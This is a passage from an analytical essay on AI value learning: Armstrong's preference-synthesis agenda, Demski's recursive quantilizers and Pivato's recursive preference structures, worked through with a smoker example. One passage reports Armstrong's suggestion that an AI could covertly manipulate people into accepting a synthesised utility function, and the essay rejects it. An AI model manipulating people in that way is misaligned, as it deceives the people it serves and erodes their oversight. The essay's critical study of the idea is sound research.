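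A meta-preference can therefore remove any number of preferences, as long as none of them outweighs it. One with weight 2 removed preferences with a total weight of 3, and it could have removed a thousand preferences of weight 2. Suppose a person says, with weight 30, that nothing should count unless they can give a reason for it. The rule would delete every preference of weight 30 or less that they couldn't explain, which might include most of their tastes in food and music. This breaks the condition that limits how much any one meta-preference can override. The 2018 averaging did better here because each of those tastes would have kept at least half its weight.

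Charlie Steiner raised a broader version of this worry in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He pointed out that people often say things about how to reason about preferences that would be disastrous if a system followed them. He argued that the scheme would work well if people were reliable sources on how to combine their preferences, but they aren't. It also relies on answers to isolated questions instead of building one model of the person that could show when an answer is out of character.

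The agenda contains some protection against this. Weak meta-preferences don't automatically override strong preferences, and the system includes very general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, which should pull the result away from catastrophe. Armstrong also restricts what people can change about the method. They can ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, but can't require the final utility function to be simple. In the robot example, the system mixes the standard result with the one the robot prefers, according to the weight of the robot's meta-preference about the method and a default weight for the standard method. If the default weight is 10 and the meta-preference has weight 2, the preferred result counts for a sixth. The designer sets the default weight and so decides how hard the method is to change.

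These precautions should help against disasters that the person already has a strong preference against. They do much less for many small preferences that the person disowns in a single confident statement, because no strong preference protects any of them. A partial remedy would be to show people which preferences a statement would delete before the system accepts it. *Toy model 6: Rationality and partial preferences* goes partway by having the system explain a contradiction to the person and ask them to settle it, although their answer may depend on how the system phrases the question. People may also leave the contradiction unresolved, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects often did.

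Steiner's other main objection was that the agenda relies on too many parts designed by hand. He cited the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods using a lot of computing power have tended to beat systems built on human insight. Armstrong replied in the Future of Life Institute interview that this lesson comes from problems where researchers can check the answer, such as winning a game or classifying an image. There is no correct utility function to check a synthesis against, so more data can't show whether it has oversimplified someone's values. This is a good defence of hand-designed rules for combining preferences, which express judgements that data can't supply, but a weaker one of hand-designed methods for finding preferences and predicting how people would answer questions. Researchers can test those predictions, and large models may well do this work better than anything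 designed by hand.

### Adequate rather than elegant

Armstrong aims for an adequate result and doesn't claim that his rules are the only reasonable ones. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* defines a result as adequate if it meets two conditions. It must not lead to disaster, as judged by the person's current values. Any strong value or meta-preference must also strongly influence the result, unless the person's other values point strongly the other way.

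Armstrong thinks looking for an elegant result is dangerous because the easiest way to make values fit together is to discard most of them. Someone who cares only about pleasure has very tidy values, as does someone indifferent to everything, whose preferences and meta-preferences agree perfectly. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong described an imaginary version of himself who keeps trying to become more compassionate. He comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally wants to remove humans because they damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, but the original Armstrong would be horrified by the last. Armstrong therefore wants the result to stay close to the person's starting preferences, except those that rest on factual mistakes.

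An adequate method should also tolerate small errors in the weights. Armstrong's example is someone torn between total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average. A powerful AI might create very different futures depending on whether the split was 45–55 or 55–45. Armstrong argues that if the person would accept the future that a 50–50 split leads to, they should accept the other two as well, because nobody knows their own values to within 5 percentage points. A strong optimiser may turn small errors into large ones, a problem associated with Goodhart's law. Armstrong hopes his method avoids this but has no proof that it does.

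Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety on the forum LessWrong, objected that the first condition judges disaster by the person's own values. He wrote that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences, and that respecting these could produce terrible values. He would worry less if the system learned from someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. He was also concerned that one moral theory may be true, in which case people with different meta-preferences can't all be right, and giving the true theory only a small share of the future could be a catastrophe. He thought preventing this might require "metaphilosophical paternalism", which the scheme doesn't include.

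Armstrong answered that he would give such people's preferences more weight than their meta-preferences. He doubted that anyone could define moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, clearly enough to build on, but said he would follow a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it. Part of Dai's point also appears in the agenda, which states that a bigoted or selfish person's utility function will be bigoted or selfish.

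I don't think the first reply works within the scheme. Someone has to decide whose meta-preferences are terrible, and if the designer does, the result depends on the designer's values in the cases where they differ most from the person's. Reducing the weight of everyone's meta-preferences would avoid singling people out, but would also weaken the smoker's wish to quit. Mistaken preferences may also be no less dangerous than mistaken meta-preferences. The best defence is probably that the agenda covers only one person's preferences and leaves open how to combine many people's. Armstrong suggests that a later step could remove preferences for harming others. That would limit the damage from cruel people, but wouldn't help people whose meta-preferences are bad only for themselves.

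### Whether the result should be a utility function

Armstrong agrees that human preferences are far from being a utility function. He wants to construct one mainly because it is stable. Powerful systems, and people who have learned to edit their own minds, may change their preferences over time. He expects preferences that are not a utility function to drift when this happens, and a utility function to stay roughly the same. He would rather start with an adequate utility function than let preferences drift until they happen to become stable. Utility functions are also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

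In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong supported this by claiming that agents without a utility function lose value. Thornley's and Petersen's results on incomplete preferences show that this claim is too strong. But Thornley conceded that agents have little reason to keep gaps in their preferences, so part of the argument about drift still holds. Armstrong's point about order also holds. If a person's preferences don't settle a question, the answer may depend on which option they meet first, just as the ranking of the three ways of smoking depended on order when the system favoured the latest judgement.

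He also argued that little is lost by insisting on a utility function, because such a function can represent almost any pattern of preferences. For example, a rule-follower's utility function gives 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any. This is true, but it weakens the argument about stability. If a utility function over whole histories can represent someone whose choices go in circles, having one doesn't stop the circling. The stability seems to come from fixing the preferences in advance and giving the system a reason to protect them. The agenda doesn't settle whether a designer could fix a set of preferences with gaps in the same way.

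A commenter on the agenda doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object. People may care about how a machine makes decisions, such as whether it accepts correction, while a utility function usually scores states of the world. A designer can convert one into the other, but each conversion may introduce errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values have no common measure. Armstrong answers this kind of worry by copying the exchange rates people actually use when they trade one preference against another. This works for the smoker who would give up some company for some health, but not for Thornley's choice between the egg and the album, where the person has no exchange rate and the system would have to invent one.

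### What has happened since 2019

As of late 2026, no one seems to have built the full method. In 2019 Armstrong gave it at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches. The robot remains the most detailed worked example, and Armstrong made up its preferences and their weights.

*Preference synthesis illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) is the nearest thing to a trial on a person. In it, Armstrong ranked the Star Wars films by hand. He thought *Revenge of the Sith* was a decent film and wanted to put it higher, but it kept losing in direct comparisons with films outside the prequel trilogy. He concluded that he had had no ranking until he made one, and that he could have ended up with a different one. This supports his view that a system has to construct a person's utility function rather than discover it. He also found it hard to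 identify his own meta-preferences. His wish to show that *Revenge of the Sith* wasn't a bad film looked to him more like an ordinary preference. The procedure can't begin until preferences have been sorted into levels. If its inventor can't reliably do this for his opinions about films, an AI system may struggle to do it for a person's deepest values.

In 2019 Armstrong said that contradictory, changeable and manipulable preferences were relatively easy to deal with, and that the hard ones were preferences that don't yet cover a new situation. By episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he had turned to concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to cases unlike those it came from, as physicists did with mass when they learned about relativity. The agenda had mostly left this to machine learning. Even a system that had weighed a smoker's wish to quit against the craving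 would need concept extrapolation to apply that wish to a nicotine product that doesn't exist yet.

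## Endless levels and preferences that refer to themselves

Armstrong's 2019 procedure starts at the highest level of preference and works down, but people may not have a highest level. A smoker who wants to lose a craving can ask whether that wish comes from concern for their health or from years of their mother's nagging, and may prefer not to be ruled by nagging. They can then wonder whether they dismiss good advice too easily when it comes from their mother. Each thought is a judgement about the one before it, and the smoker could always add another.

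Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, describes a similar regress for designers of value learners in *Learning Normativity* (2020). A designer who can't write down human values can have a system learn them, but then has to specify how it should learn, and a mistake there could reward the system for manipulating people. The designer can have the system learn how to learn, but that requires a standard for judging how well it learns to do this. Demski thinks each step leaves a new problem one level up but still helps, because people can give useful feedback at every level.

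Other fields have the same difficulty. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, compares the designer's problem to one in moral philosophy, where someone unsure which moral theory is right may also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty. She finds the existing rules for where to stop either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and proposes a new one. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that repair their own failures. To do this, an agent has to assess its work, but the assessment can fail too, and repairing it takes a further assessment. One proposed solution is to rely on feedback from the environment, which works better for software than for preferences. An agent can run a program to see whether it crashes, but no experiment shows whether the smoker's craving or the wish to lose it deserves more weight.

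### Stopping at a finite level

A system could copy only the few levels that people, having finite brains, presumably work out. Charlie Steiner objects that value learning would then amount to perfect imitation of people, including habits of thought they would like to lose. Demski adds, in the comments on *Normativity* (2020), that the justification for a belief or norm need not already be in anyone's head. He compares people to a Turing machine, a simple device with a finite core that can still surprise us when given more tape. For example, a smoker who has never considered whether guilt should count may form a view when someone asks.

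If the designer chooses the last level instead, that choice can determine the outcome. Suppose the smoker has a craving of weight 40, and each higher preference is a preference against the one below it. Each preference's weight, after adjustment by the one above, is subtracted from the weight of the one below. The table shows how much of the craving remains if every higher preference also has weight 40, and if each has half the weight of the one below.

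| Levels included | Craving, if all weights are 40 | Craving, if weights halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 40 | 27.5 |

With equal weights, the smoker gets cigarettes if the designer stops at an odd level and none if the designer stops at an even one. If each level has half the weight of the one before, the result approaches 26.7, and stopping early causes an error no larger than the weight of the next level. Limiting the number of levels is therefore harmless if higher preferences get weaker quickly enough.

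Nobody knows whether preferences get weaker at higher levels. Experiments have not clearly measured even third-level preferences, and someone with firm principles about how to reason may hold those principles more strongly than any particular desire. Economists can define the whole endless series of levels at once using recursive types, but a system can't work out from that definition what a particular smoker's higher-level preferences are.

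### Generators and patches

Steiner distinguishes two ways of taking all the levels into account. One is the "generator" view, in which each level produces the one below it. The smoker's view of what kind of person they should be produces their views about cravings, which produce their choices. One mind computes every level, even though the series seems endless. A system can therefore look for a fixed point, a set of values that this mind would leave unchanged after judging it by those same values. Steiner adds that the fixed point should preferably agree with human judgement in easy cases.

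He prefers the "patch" view, in which the system starts with object-level preferences and treats higher levels as corrections that quickly become small. The levels can come from different parts of the system, rather than from a single model of a mind applied to ever more abstract questions. One part might represent what the smoker wants, and another might represent how people tend to change when they improve.

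Steiner imagines asking an AI system for its representation of what people want, and then for what they would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. The system would answer the second question by shifting its first answer in a direction it had learned to associate with improvement, rather than by simulating anyone's self-improvement. People do much the same when they ask themselves what a better person would do, since they draw on ideas they already have about better people.

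This takes less computation than simulating years of reflection, and it may be safer, because the system never follows a long chain of reasoning to a strange conclusion. But it depends on those ready-made ideas. If most descriptions of self-improvement in the system's training data involve giving up smoking, it may correct the preferences of a smoker who has no wish to quit. Steiner accepts that a system might need to model the process of reflection more explicitly.

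### When repeated correction settles

Both views need repeated correction to settle somewhere. Suppose a smoker holds two values, "I should be disciplined" and "I should be easy-going". Each has an original weight of 0.5, and each reduces the other by k times its own current weight, with a floor at zero. If x and y are the current weights, the next ones are

x′ = max(0, 0.5 − ky) and y′ = max(0, 0.5 − kx).

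At k = 0.5, both weights settle at 1/3 from any starting values. For example, if both start at 0.5 and the system updates them together, they go to 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, overshooting 1/3 by less each time.

At k = 1, any weights for discipline and ease that add up to 0.5 are stable under further correction, such as 0.5 and 0, or 0.2 and 0.3. The smoker's original weights give no reason to prefer one split over another, so the result depends on the starting point or on which value the system updates first.

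At k = 2, the weights are stable when discipline has its full weight of 0.5 and ease has zero, or the reverse. They also balance at 1/6 each, but this balance is unstable. From 0.17 and 0.16, repeated correction takes the first value to 0.5 and the second to zero. If both start at 0.5, each reduces the other to zero. Both then return to 0.5 because a value with zero weight can't reduce the other, and the cycle repeats forever.

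The condition that guarantees a single answer is that the procedure is a contraction, meaning that it always brings different starting points closer together. Let f be the procedure, and let w and w* be any two sets of weights. Then f is a contraction if there is a number L below 1 such that

distance(f(w), f(w*)) ≤ L × distance(w, w*).

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, f then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated correction approaches it from any start. Each correction multiplies the error by at most L. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one weight, L in the example is k, so the guarantee holds when k is below 1.

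This condition is demanding. In Armstrong's 2018 scheme, a value that fully disowns another subtracts its whole weight, which corresponds to k = 1, just outside the guarantee. (He averages over the possible orders instead of looking for stable weights.) The condition also gets harder to meet as the number of values grows. If twenty values all criticise one another equally, each is criticised by nineteen others, so k has to be below 1/19, or about 0.05. People whose values conflict only mildly may meet the condition, but they need this kind of help least.

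Philosophers who study uncertainty about norms have a related result, which is that endless doubt about how to handle doubt can still lead to a definite number. Suppose the smoker is evenly split on whether the wish to quit should count fully (a score of 1) or not at all (0). The smoker is also evenly split between two rules for handling such doubts. One rule takes the average, which gives 0.5. The other goes halfway from the average to the highest score, which gives 0.75. Applying both rules to those two answers gives 0.625 and 0.6875. The gap between the answers shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and they approach 2/3.

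That works because both rules produce a compromise between the scores. If the second rule always took the lowest score, its answer would stay at zero and the average would move closer to zero at every level. The final answer would be zero even if the smoker gave that rule only a 1% chance of being right. A value learner that passed doubts up an endless series of levels in this way could let one rule that allows no compromise decide everything, even if the person hardly believes in it.

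It is also much easier to guarantee a fixed point than a unique one. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous procedure that turns weights between 0 and 0.5 into other weights in that range has at least one fixed point. The two values therefore have one at every k, including k = 2, where repeated correction may never reach it. Brouwer's theorem doesn't determine how many fixed points there are, and neither theorem guarantees that they are any good. For example, a procedure that sets every weight to zero is a contraction, and its only fixed point is complete indifference.

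### Demski's plan to learn at every level

Demski wants a system that can learn from feedback at any level, and he models this on how people learn a language. Native speakers recognise correct usage better than they produce it, and they know useful rules of grammar that have exceptions. Nearly everyone learns the language, even though no textbook, speaker or rule is always right. He wants AI systems to learn in the same way what people should do and how they should reason about it, even though any piece of feedback could be wrong. A system might find, for instance, that someone's judgements get worse just before lunch, or that people who say they don't understand a proposal often mean that they don't like it.

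*Normativity* gives the reason for including every level. What someone should do depends on their goals and beliefs, on how unsure they are about both, and on how they ought to act when unsure, which is also uncertain. Demski suggests that human values consist of everything we would get by unpacking "should" in this way for ever. He found that the same few problems, such as systems that manipulate people or tamper with their own reward, came back each time he moved up a level, so he hoped for one solution that worked at every level.

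His first formal attempt uses quantilizers, which are deliberately mild optimisers. A quantilizer scores a pool of mostly safe options and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With 1,000 ordinary plans for helping a smoker and q = 1%, it picks one of the ten highest-scoring plans. It doesn't search for the best plan imaginable, because that plan might score well only through a mistake in the scoring. If a random plan from the pool has a probability c of being catastrophic, the chosen plan has a probability of at most c/q. For example, if c is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1%, the chosen plan has at most a 1% chance of being catastrophic.

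Somebody still has to supply the scoring, the pool and the fraction. In Demski's recursive version, other quantilizers supply them:

1. Start with a collection of packages. Each contains an answer to the user's problem, a way of scoring packages, a pool of packages that are supposedly safe to choose from, and a fraction q.
2. Draw three packages at random, and take the scoring from one, the pool from another and the fraction from the last.
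3. Score the pool and pick a package at random from the top fraction. That is one member of the next collection.
4. Repeat until the next collection is complete, and then use it in place of the old one.
5. Stop when another round no longer changes the mix of packages. Draw one and use its answer.

The final mix is a fixed point of the whole procedure, so it represents an endless series of levels without anyone computing them all. A person can mark an answer as bad, which counts against every package that gives it. They can also criticise how a package scores others, or point out suspicious code inside it. Because the same packages operate at every level, a lesson about manipulation at one level can carry over to the rest.

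However, Demski wrote that there will be "lots of crazy fixed points", and which one the system reaches depends on the starting collection. Harmful packages in that collection could select innocent-looking successors with subtle flaws and then disappear from the mix, so feedback on the final result would no longer reach them. He considered it a more serious flaw that the system used a fixed rule to turn feedback into adjustments, so learning more about what people mean didn't help it understand their feedback.

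*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) repairs both flaws, at least in its ideal form. People supply the first pool and scoring rule, and the first round takes all their feedback literally. Later rounds use the packages' own scoring, which can interpret the same feedback more intelligently. People therefore always influence the result, but the system can still conclude that they didn't mean exactly what they said. In practice, people would add feedback as they watched the system work, and Demski warns that a half-trained system might already be sure they were mistaken.

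Demski then listed several reasons to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point. The bound c/q applies to only one round, so if every round carries a 1% risk, the bound for a hundred rounds is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The total would stay below 2% if each round had half the risk of the one before, but he could not show that the packages would improve fast enough. Random choices can also cause drift, because one bad scoring rule selects bad packages, which then supply the scoring and pools for later rounds.

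The last difficulty is that many sets of values are as coherent as human ones, and an agent holding them would approve of them just as firmly. Suppose one package in a million fits human values well, while ten in a million fit some rival set. Finding the good one requires q to be about one in a million, but c is at least ten in a million, so c/q is above 1 and gives no guarantee. The first pool must already contain mostly good packages, and building such a pool requires much of the knowledge about human values that the system was supposed to learn.

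In a 2021 review of the agenda, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman identified the same dependence on the starting point. They wrote that a single level that accepts feedback about itself would stop the regress, but that different self-examining processes might not reach the same conclusions. Combining all the levels into one learner assumes that together they contain a finite amount of useful information. If every level matters as much as the one before, as in the table where every weight is 40, the answer never settles. They also doubted the comparison with language, which has no single correct usage. Journalism and fiction have different standards, and a person's standards for being a good parent and a good friend may be just as hard to unify.

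In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter asked why a system should handle feedback at levels where people never give any. The reviewer also asked whether Demski would accept a system that stopped at level five if nobody could give feedback beyond it. Demski answered that the system should work out what people would have said with more working memory, but admitted that the simplest extrapolation would just copy their confusion at high levels. The reviewer preferred a system that falls back on safe behaviour outside a list of approved situations, which people can extend as they learn to trust the system. That seems more practical while people can still check what the system does, though they would have to decide which of the smoker's preferences belong on the list.

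Another commenter pointed out that a procedure needs fixed rules to have a fixed point, so the system can't be free to revise everything. Demski replied that a computer's hardware is also fixed, yet it can run almost any program. He wants a rigid base that assumes very little. But the base would still influence which fixed point the system reaches, and judging by Demski's own list of problems, this influence could be large.

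### Preferences that refer to themselves

A single preference can create a loop by applying to itself. Armstrong's example is "I want a simple moral system". This preference is itself simple, so giving simple preferences extra weight strengthens it. Suppose the preference starts with a weight of 10 and adds k times its current weight to every simple preference, including itself. Its final weight w must satisfy w = 10 + kw, so w = 10/(1 − k). The final weight is 20 at k = 0.5 and 100 at k = 0.9. At k = 1 there is no solution, and the weight grows without limit.

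"I want my values to be complex" is itself a simple preference, so it undermines itself. A system that follows it by deleting every simple preference must delete this one too, but then has no reason to have deleted it. The contradiction disappears if preferences have weights. Suppose this preference starts with a weight of 10 and subtracts its current weight from that of every simple preference. Its own weight must then satisfy w = 10 − w, so w = 5. Applying the correction repeatedly from 10 still alternates between 10 and zero, but a system could solve the equation directly. Armstrong thinks such paradoxes are manageable with some form of logical uncertainty, which means giving degrees of belief to statements that one can't prove or disprove.

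He worries more that people often reject values because someone else has imposed them. Nearly everyone has at least a weak preference of the form "reject whatever values a machine assigns me". If a system tells the smoker, "This is what you really want", the smoker may well say no, whatever "this" is. No set of values that a machine assigns can satisfy this preference, so any assigned set that includes it must partly conflict with itself.

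Armstrong has only partial replies. He says the preference is usually weak, and that people's other preferences should stop a system from altering people until they agree with its answer. He also thinks people object more to the way they received the answer than to its content. If so, the objection counts equally against every answer a machine could impose, so it doesn't affect which is best. It does count in favour of letting people help build the answer, and Armstrong suggests a system could offer a first version and refine it with the person.

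He also suggested that if the result were known to be fairly safe, we might want the system to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter objected that people who found out would trust the system less and rebel more, and asked why it shouldn't simply let them change their minds. The commenter has the better argument, because someone who doesn't want a machine to assign their values presumably doesn't want it to do so secretly either.

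### A nearby lake or a distant ocean

When people change their preferences, they usually change their meta-preferences too, and so change which further changes they will want. Steiner's talk compares this process to water flowing downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for someone still recognisably human, with some updated preferences and perhaps a little more consistency. Or it may run into the Mississippi and out to the ocean, which stands for a dull state that preserves almost nothing of where a person started. Many different people would end up there.

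In this picture, a guarantee of a single answer could be a bad sign. If a procedure is a contraction and uses only a person's current values, it moves everyone towards the same fixed point, whatever they valued at the start. The example with k = 0.5 avoids this because its formula keeps the original weights of 0.5, so someone with different original weights gets a different answer. A designer who wants the lake should therefore return to the person's original preferences in every round, as Demski does with human feedback in the first round of his revised plan.

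People can change abruptly, whereas water passes through every point on its way, so reaching a nearby lake involves little change and reaching a distant ocean involves a lot. Steiner mentions reading a textbook that makes someone more intelligent and also happens to alter their meta-preferences in an unrelated way. A jump like that could take a smoker past the nearby lake to very different values in one step.

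He considered repairing this by averaging over the many ways a person might change themselves, but he expected the jumps to spoil the average. He had more hope for describing people by a large number of abstract features. Neural networks can turn one face into another through a series of images that all still look like faces, and a similar description of values might turn a jump into a smooth path.

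The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that the jumps mattered so much. He said we could still call the ocean bad, or decide that a place one jump away is close after all. Steiner more or less agreed, but was reluctant to call a change small just because it took one jump. He was right to be reluctant, since a single pill might turn the smoker into someone they would despise. A smooth path doesn't guarantee a small change either, just as a series of images can lead from one person's face to another's even if every image in between looks like a person.

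## Economic models that define preferences over preferences

A procedure that keeps correcting preferences may settle in several places or nowhere. Whether or not it settles, economists have shown that the endless series of preferences about preferences can be defined, loops included. *Universal recursive preference structures* (Marcus Pivato, 2024) builds a model that holds every level at once and proves that it is free of contradiction. Pivato wanted to know how an ideally rational agent could choose its own preferences, since an agent with no say in them is arguably not autonomous. He was not describing how people actually form preferences.

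### One level at a time

In a talk on this work, Pivato began with the familiar hierarchy of first-order, second-order and higher-order preferences. A rational agent would use its second-order preference to pick the best first-order one, then use that preference to pick an outcome.

The hierarchy of preferences never ends, and it includes rankings that no one could have. It also separates a person's view of outcomes from their view of preferences, although people care about the combination. Pivato gives the example of one person who prefers scotch and another who prefers bourbon. We can sensibly ask whether it is better to be the scotch drinker with a glass of bourbon or the bourbon drinker with a glass of scotch, but separate rankings of drinks and tastes don't determine which is better. A second-order preference should therefore rank pairs of an outcome and a first-order preference, and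 a third-order preference should rank triples.

This repair makes the hierarchy enormous. With two outcomes and no ties, there are 2 first-order preferences, 24 second-order ones and about 10¹⁵⁰ third-order ones.

The levels of preference also have to be consistent with each other. *Three related papers on autonomy, recursive preferences, and continuous preferences* (2025), an announcement by Pivato, describes a companion paper that gives conditions for internal coherence and rational choice in both the hierarchy and his later model. One obvious candidate for such a condition is that when two pairs combine different outcomes with the same first-order preference, the second-order preference ranks the pairs in the same order as the first-order preference ranks the outcomes. A smoker would violate this condition if their first-order preference put smoking above abstaining but their second-order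 preference put "abstaining, with the craving" above "smoking, with the craving".

### Types that rank types

Pivato's other model replaces the levels with a set of types, T. A type is a complete description of the kind of person one could be. Each type ranks pairs of a type and an outcome, so it has a preference over T × X, where X is the set of outcomes. Pivato calls this a recursive preference structure.

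Suppose there are three types: an unwilling smoker (U), a contented smoker (C) and an abstainer (A). Each could end up with or without a cigarette.

| Type | Its ranking of the six pairs, best first |
|---|---|
| U | A without, A with, U with, U without, C with, C without |
| C | C with, U with, C without, U without, A with, A without |
| A | A without, A with, U without, U with, C without, C with |

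We hold a type fixed to find out what it wants at the object level. U ranks "U with" above "U without", so U wants the cigarette. But U ranks both of the abstainer's pairs at the top, which is a meta-preference for being an abstainer. The table also contains a third-level preference. U and C both want cigarettes but differ in how they feel about wanting them, and U would rather stay unwilling than become contented. A system that made U happy with the craving would move U to the bottom of U's own ranking.

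Three rows are therefore enough to state preferences at every level, because the types that do the ranking are also the types being ranked. The levels also can't conflict, because a type's object-level preference is derived from its ranking of pairs. The drawback is that a craving counts as a preference only if the person would rather act on it. Someone who craves a cigarette but would still rather not smoke is modelled as preferring to abstain.

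### The counting obstacle

An agent with only three types to choose from has little autonomy. Pivato calls a structure fully autonomous if, for every possible preference over pairs, some type has that preference. This looks impossible, because adding types also adds possible preferences. Three types and two outcomes make six pairs, which can be ranked in 720 ways without ties. With 720 types, one for each ranking, there would be 1,440 pairs, and the number of ways to rank those has more than 3,900 digits.

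A version of Cantor's diagonal argument shows why having infinitely many types doesn't help by itself. Suppose a contrarian wants each type to get the outcome it doesn't prefer. The contrarian ranks going without a cigarette higher for any type that prefers having one, and ranks having one higher for every other type. If the contrarian were one of the types, it would prefer having a cigarette exactly when it did not. So no type can have this preference, however many types there are.

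Pivato removes the obstacle by allowing only continuous preferences. If a type strictly prefers one pair to another, it must still do so after small enough changes to both pairs. (This condition concerns similar options, unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom, which concerns probabilities.) The contrarian's preferences usually violate this condition. Suppose types range gradually from those who want cigarettes to those who don't. The contrarian's strict preference reverses at the boundary, although the types on either side are nearly identical.

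Pivato also allows incomplete preferences, because he thinks an autonomous agent should be free to regard some options as incommensurable. A continuous contrarian would have to leave the boundary cases unranked, which this allows. A type can have this weaker contrarian preference without contradiction if it is itself a boundary case, with no preference about its own smoking.

He proves that, under these restrictions, fully autonomous structures exist whenever the outcomes form a compact metric space, as every finite set of outcomes does. Each type can be an infinite string of zeros and ones, because a string can record the answers to an infinite list of yes-or-no questions, and those answers determine a continuous preference.

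Continuity helps only if there are infinitely many types. Any ranking of finitely many distinct options is continuous, so the counting obstacle still applies to any system that can represent only a fixed, finite number of types. Such a system can be given only part of the structure.

The gaps are also a problem because an incomplete preference has no utility function. Pivato shows that one can avoid gaps by counting every unranked pair as a tie. But those ties need not be transitive, so someone might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefer A to C. The choice is between giving up completeness and giving up transitivity, as in Raleigh's example of the egg and the wedding album. Neither option gives the kind of preference that Armstrong wants a system to optimise.

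### A structure that contains an image of every other

The main theorem is that, for any compact set of outcomes, there is a structure into which every other structure over those outcomes translates in exactly one way. Pivato calls this structure universal. A translation matches each type in one structure with a type in the other, so that their preferences correspond. Universal structures over the same outcomes differ only in the names of their types.

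Pivato's proof builds it in stages:

1. Start with a single type about which nothing is specified.
2. Treat every allowed preference over outcomes as a type.
3. Treat every allowed preference over pairs of those types and outcomes as a new, more detailed type.
4. Repeat the previous step forever.

A type in the universal structure is an infinite sequence of descriptions, one from each stage, each adding detail to the one before. Adding another stage produces the same structure, so every allowed preference over its types and outcomes belongs to exactly one of its types. The limit of the hierarchy is therefore itself a recursive model.

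Mathematicians call the result a terminal coalgebra. A coalgebra is, roughly, a set whose members are described in terms of the set itself, as types are here. "Terminal" means that every other coalgebra of the same kind can be translated into it in exactly one way. Game theorists use similar structures to model players' beliefs about one another's beliefs.

A computer could not write out the construction. With two outcomes, the second step gives five types, because Pivato also lets a type ignore an outcome. The third step gives more than seven trillion types.

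Universality is also weaker than it sounds, because a translation can merge types. It then keeps a type's preference between two merged options only if the type prefers every version of one to every version of the other. Suppose we merge U, C and A. U ranks "A without" above "U with", but "U with" above "U without". Neither having cigarettes nor going without always ranks higher for U, so the translation drops U's preferences about them. The same is true of C and A, so all three can be merged into one type that has no preference about smoking. Each structure has only one translation into the universal structure, so that translation merges them this way and loses the conflict that made U's case worth modelling.

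Pivato was aware that translations might lose too much. He proves that two types stay distinct if they have different preferences about outcomes and those preferences override every preference about types. In the example, changing one row would be enough. If A ranked every pair without a cigarette above every pair with one, A would stay distinct, and U and C would then stay distinct too because they have different attitudes to being A or a smoker. Whether the universal structure distinguishes an unwilling smoker from a contented one may thus depend on an abstainer's preferences about other people's smoking.

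### When a type would choose itself

In this model, Pivato defines a rational choice as a recursively optimal one. A type and an outcome form a recursively optimal pair if that type ranks no other pair above it. Someone who became that type and got that outcome would not want to change either.

A model with two types and one outcome, where the types have only each other to compare, is enough to show how this can go wrong.

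| What s prefers | What t prefers | Recursively optimal types |
|---|---|---|
| being t | being s | none |
| being s | being t | both |
| being s | being s | s only |
| being t | being t | t only |

In the first row, each type would rather be the other, as when ambitious and contented people might envy each other. An agent that acted on these preferences would switch back and forth forever. In the second row, each type would rather be itself, so there are two optima, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

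The three smokers are in a similar position. "A without" is optimal because A ranks it first, and "C with" is optimal because C ranks it first, so neither type would agree to become the other. The actual person, U, prefers "A without", but using that preference to decide between them adds a rule that gives special authority to the person's current type. The rule also fails if the type that the person most wants to be would rather be someone else.

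Incomplete preferences make optimal types easier to find, but optimality then tells us less. A type is optimal if it does not prefer another type to itself, possibly only because it does not rank the two. If neither s nor t ranks the two types, both are optimal, although neither ranks itself at least as high as the other.

Continuity can also help an optimum to exist. In one of Pivato's examples, each type has an ideal pair of type and outcome, and ranks all other pairs by how close they are to it. If a type's ideal pair contains that same type, the pair is recursively optimal. Suppose types are numbers from 0, for no ambition, to 1, for total ambition, and the ideal of type t is 1 − t. If only the two extremes are available, each wants to be the other and there is no optimum, but if the whole range is available, type 0.5 wants to stay as it is. This again follows from Brouwer's theorem,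 which depends on the shape of the set of types. If the types form a circle and each type's ideal is slightly further round, no type is its own ideal.

Translating a structure into the universal one doesn't solve the problem. Pivato proves that an optimal pair stays optimal after translation, but a pair that is optimal after translation may not have been optimal before it. With one outcome, the universal structure has just one type, so the two types that envied each other become a single type with no other type to envy. An optimum found there may result from this merging and give no information about the people it was supposed to represent.

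### Preferring to act on a preference

Pivato's types are hard to observe because nobody can watch a smoker choose between personalities. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, gives a definition closer to behaviour: to prefer a preference is to prefer acting as if one had it. In this model, people rank acts of choosing, written (x, A), where x is the option taken from menu A. For example, someone might rank refusing an offered cigarette above accepting it, whatever the effects on their health.

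Ji assumes that people's rankings of these acts obey eight axioms, which fall into four groups:

- Only the chosen option matters. How the person ranks the options they turned down makes no difference, and neither does whether they chose out of preference or indifference.
- The ranking is complete and transitive, and satisfies independence and continuity.
- The person has an ideal ranking of options that stays the same from menu to menu. For example, they think they should always prefer abstaining to smoking.
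- Relativity: for any two menus, there is an act of choosing from one that is exactly as good as some act of choosing from the other.

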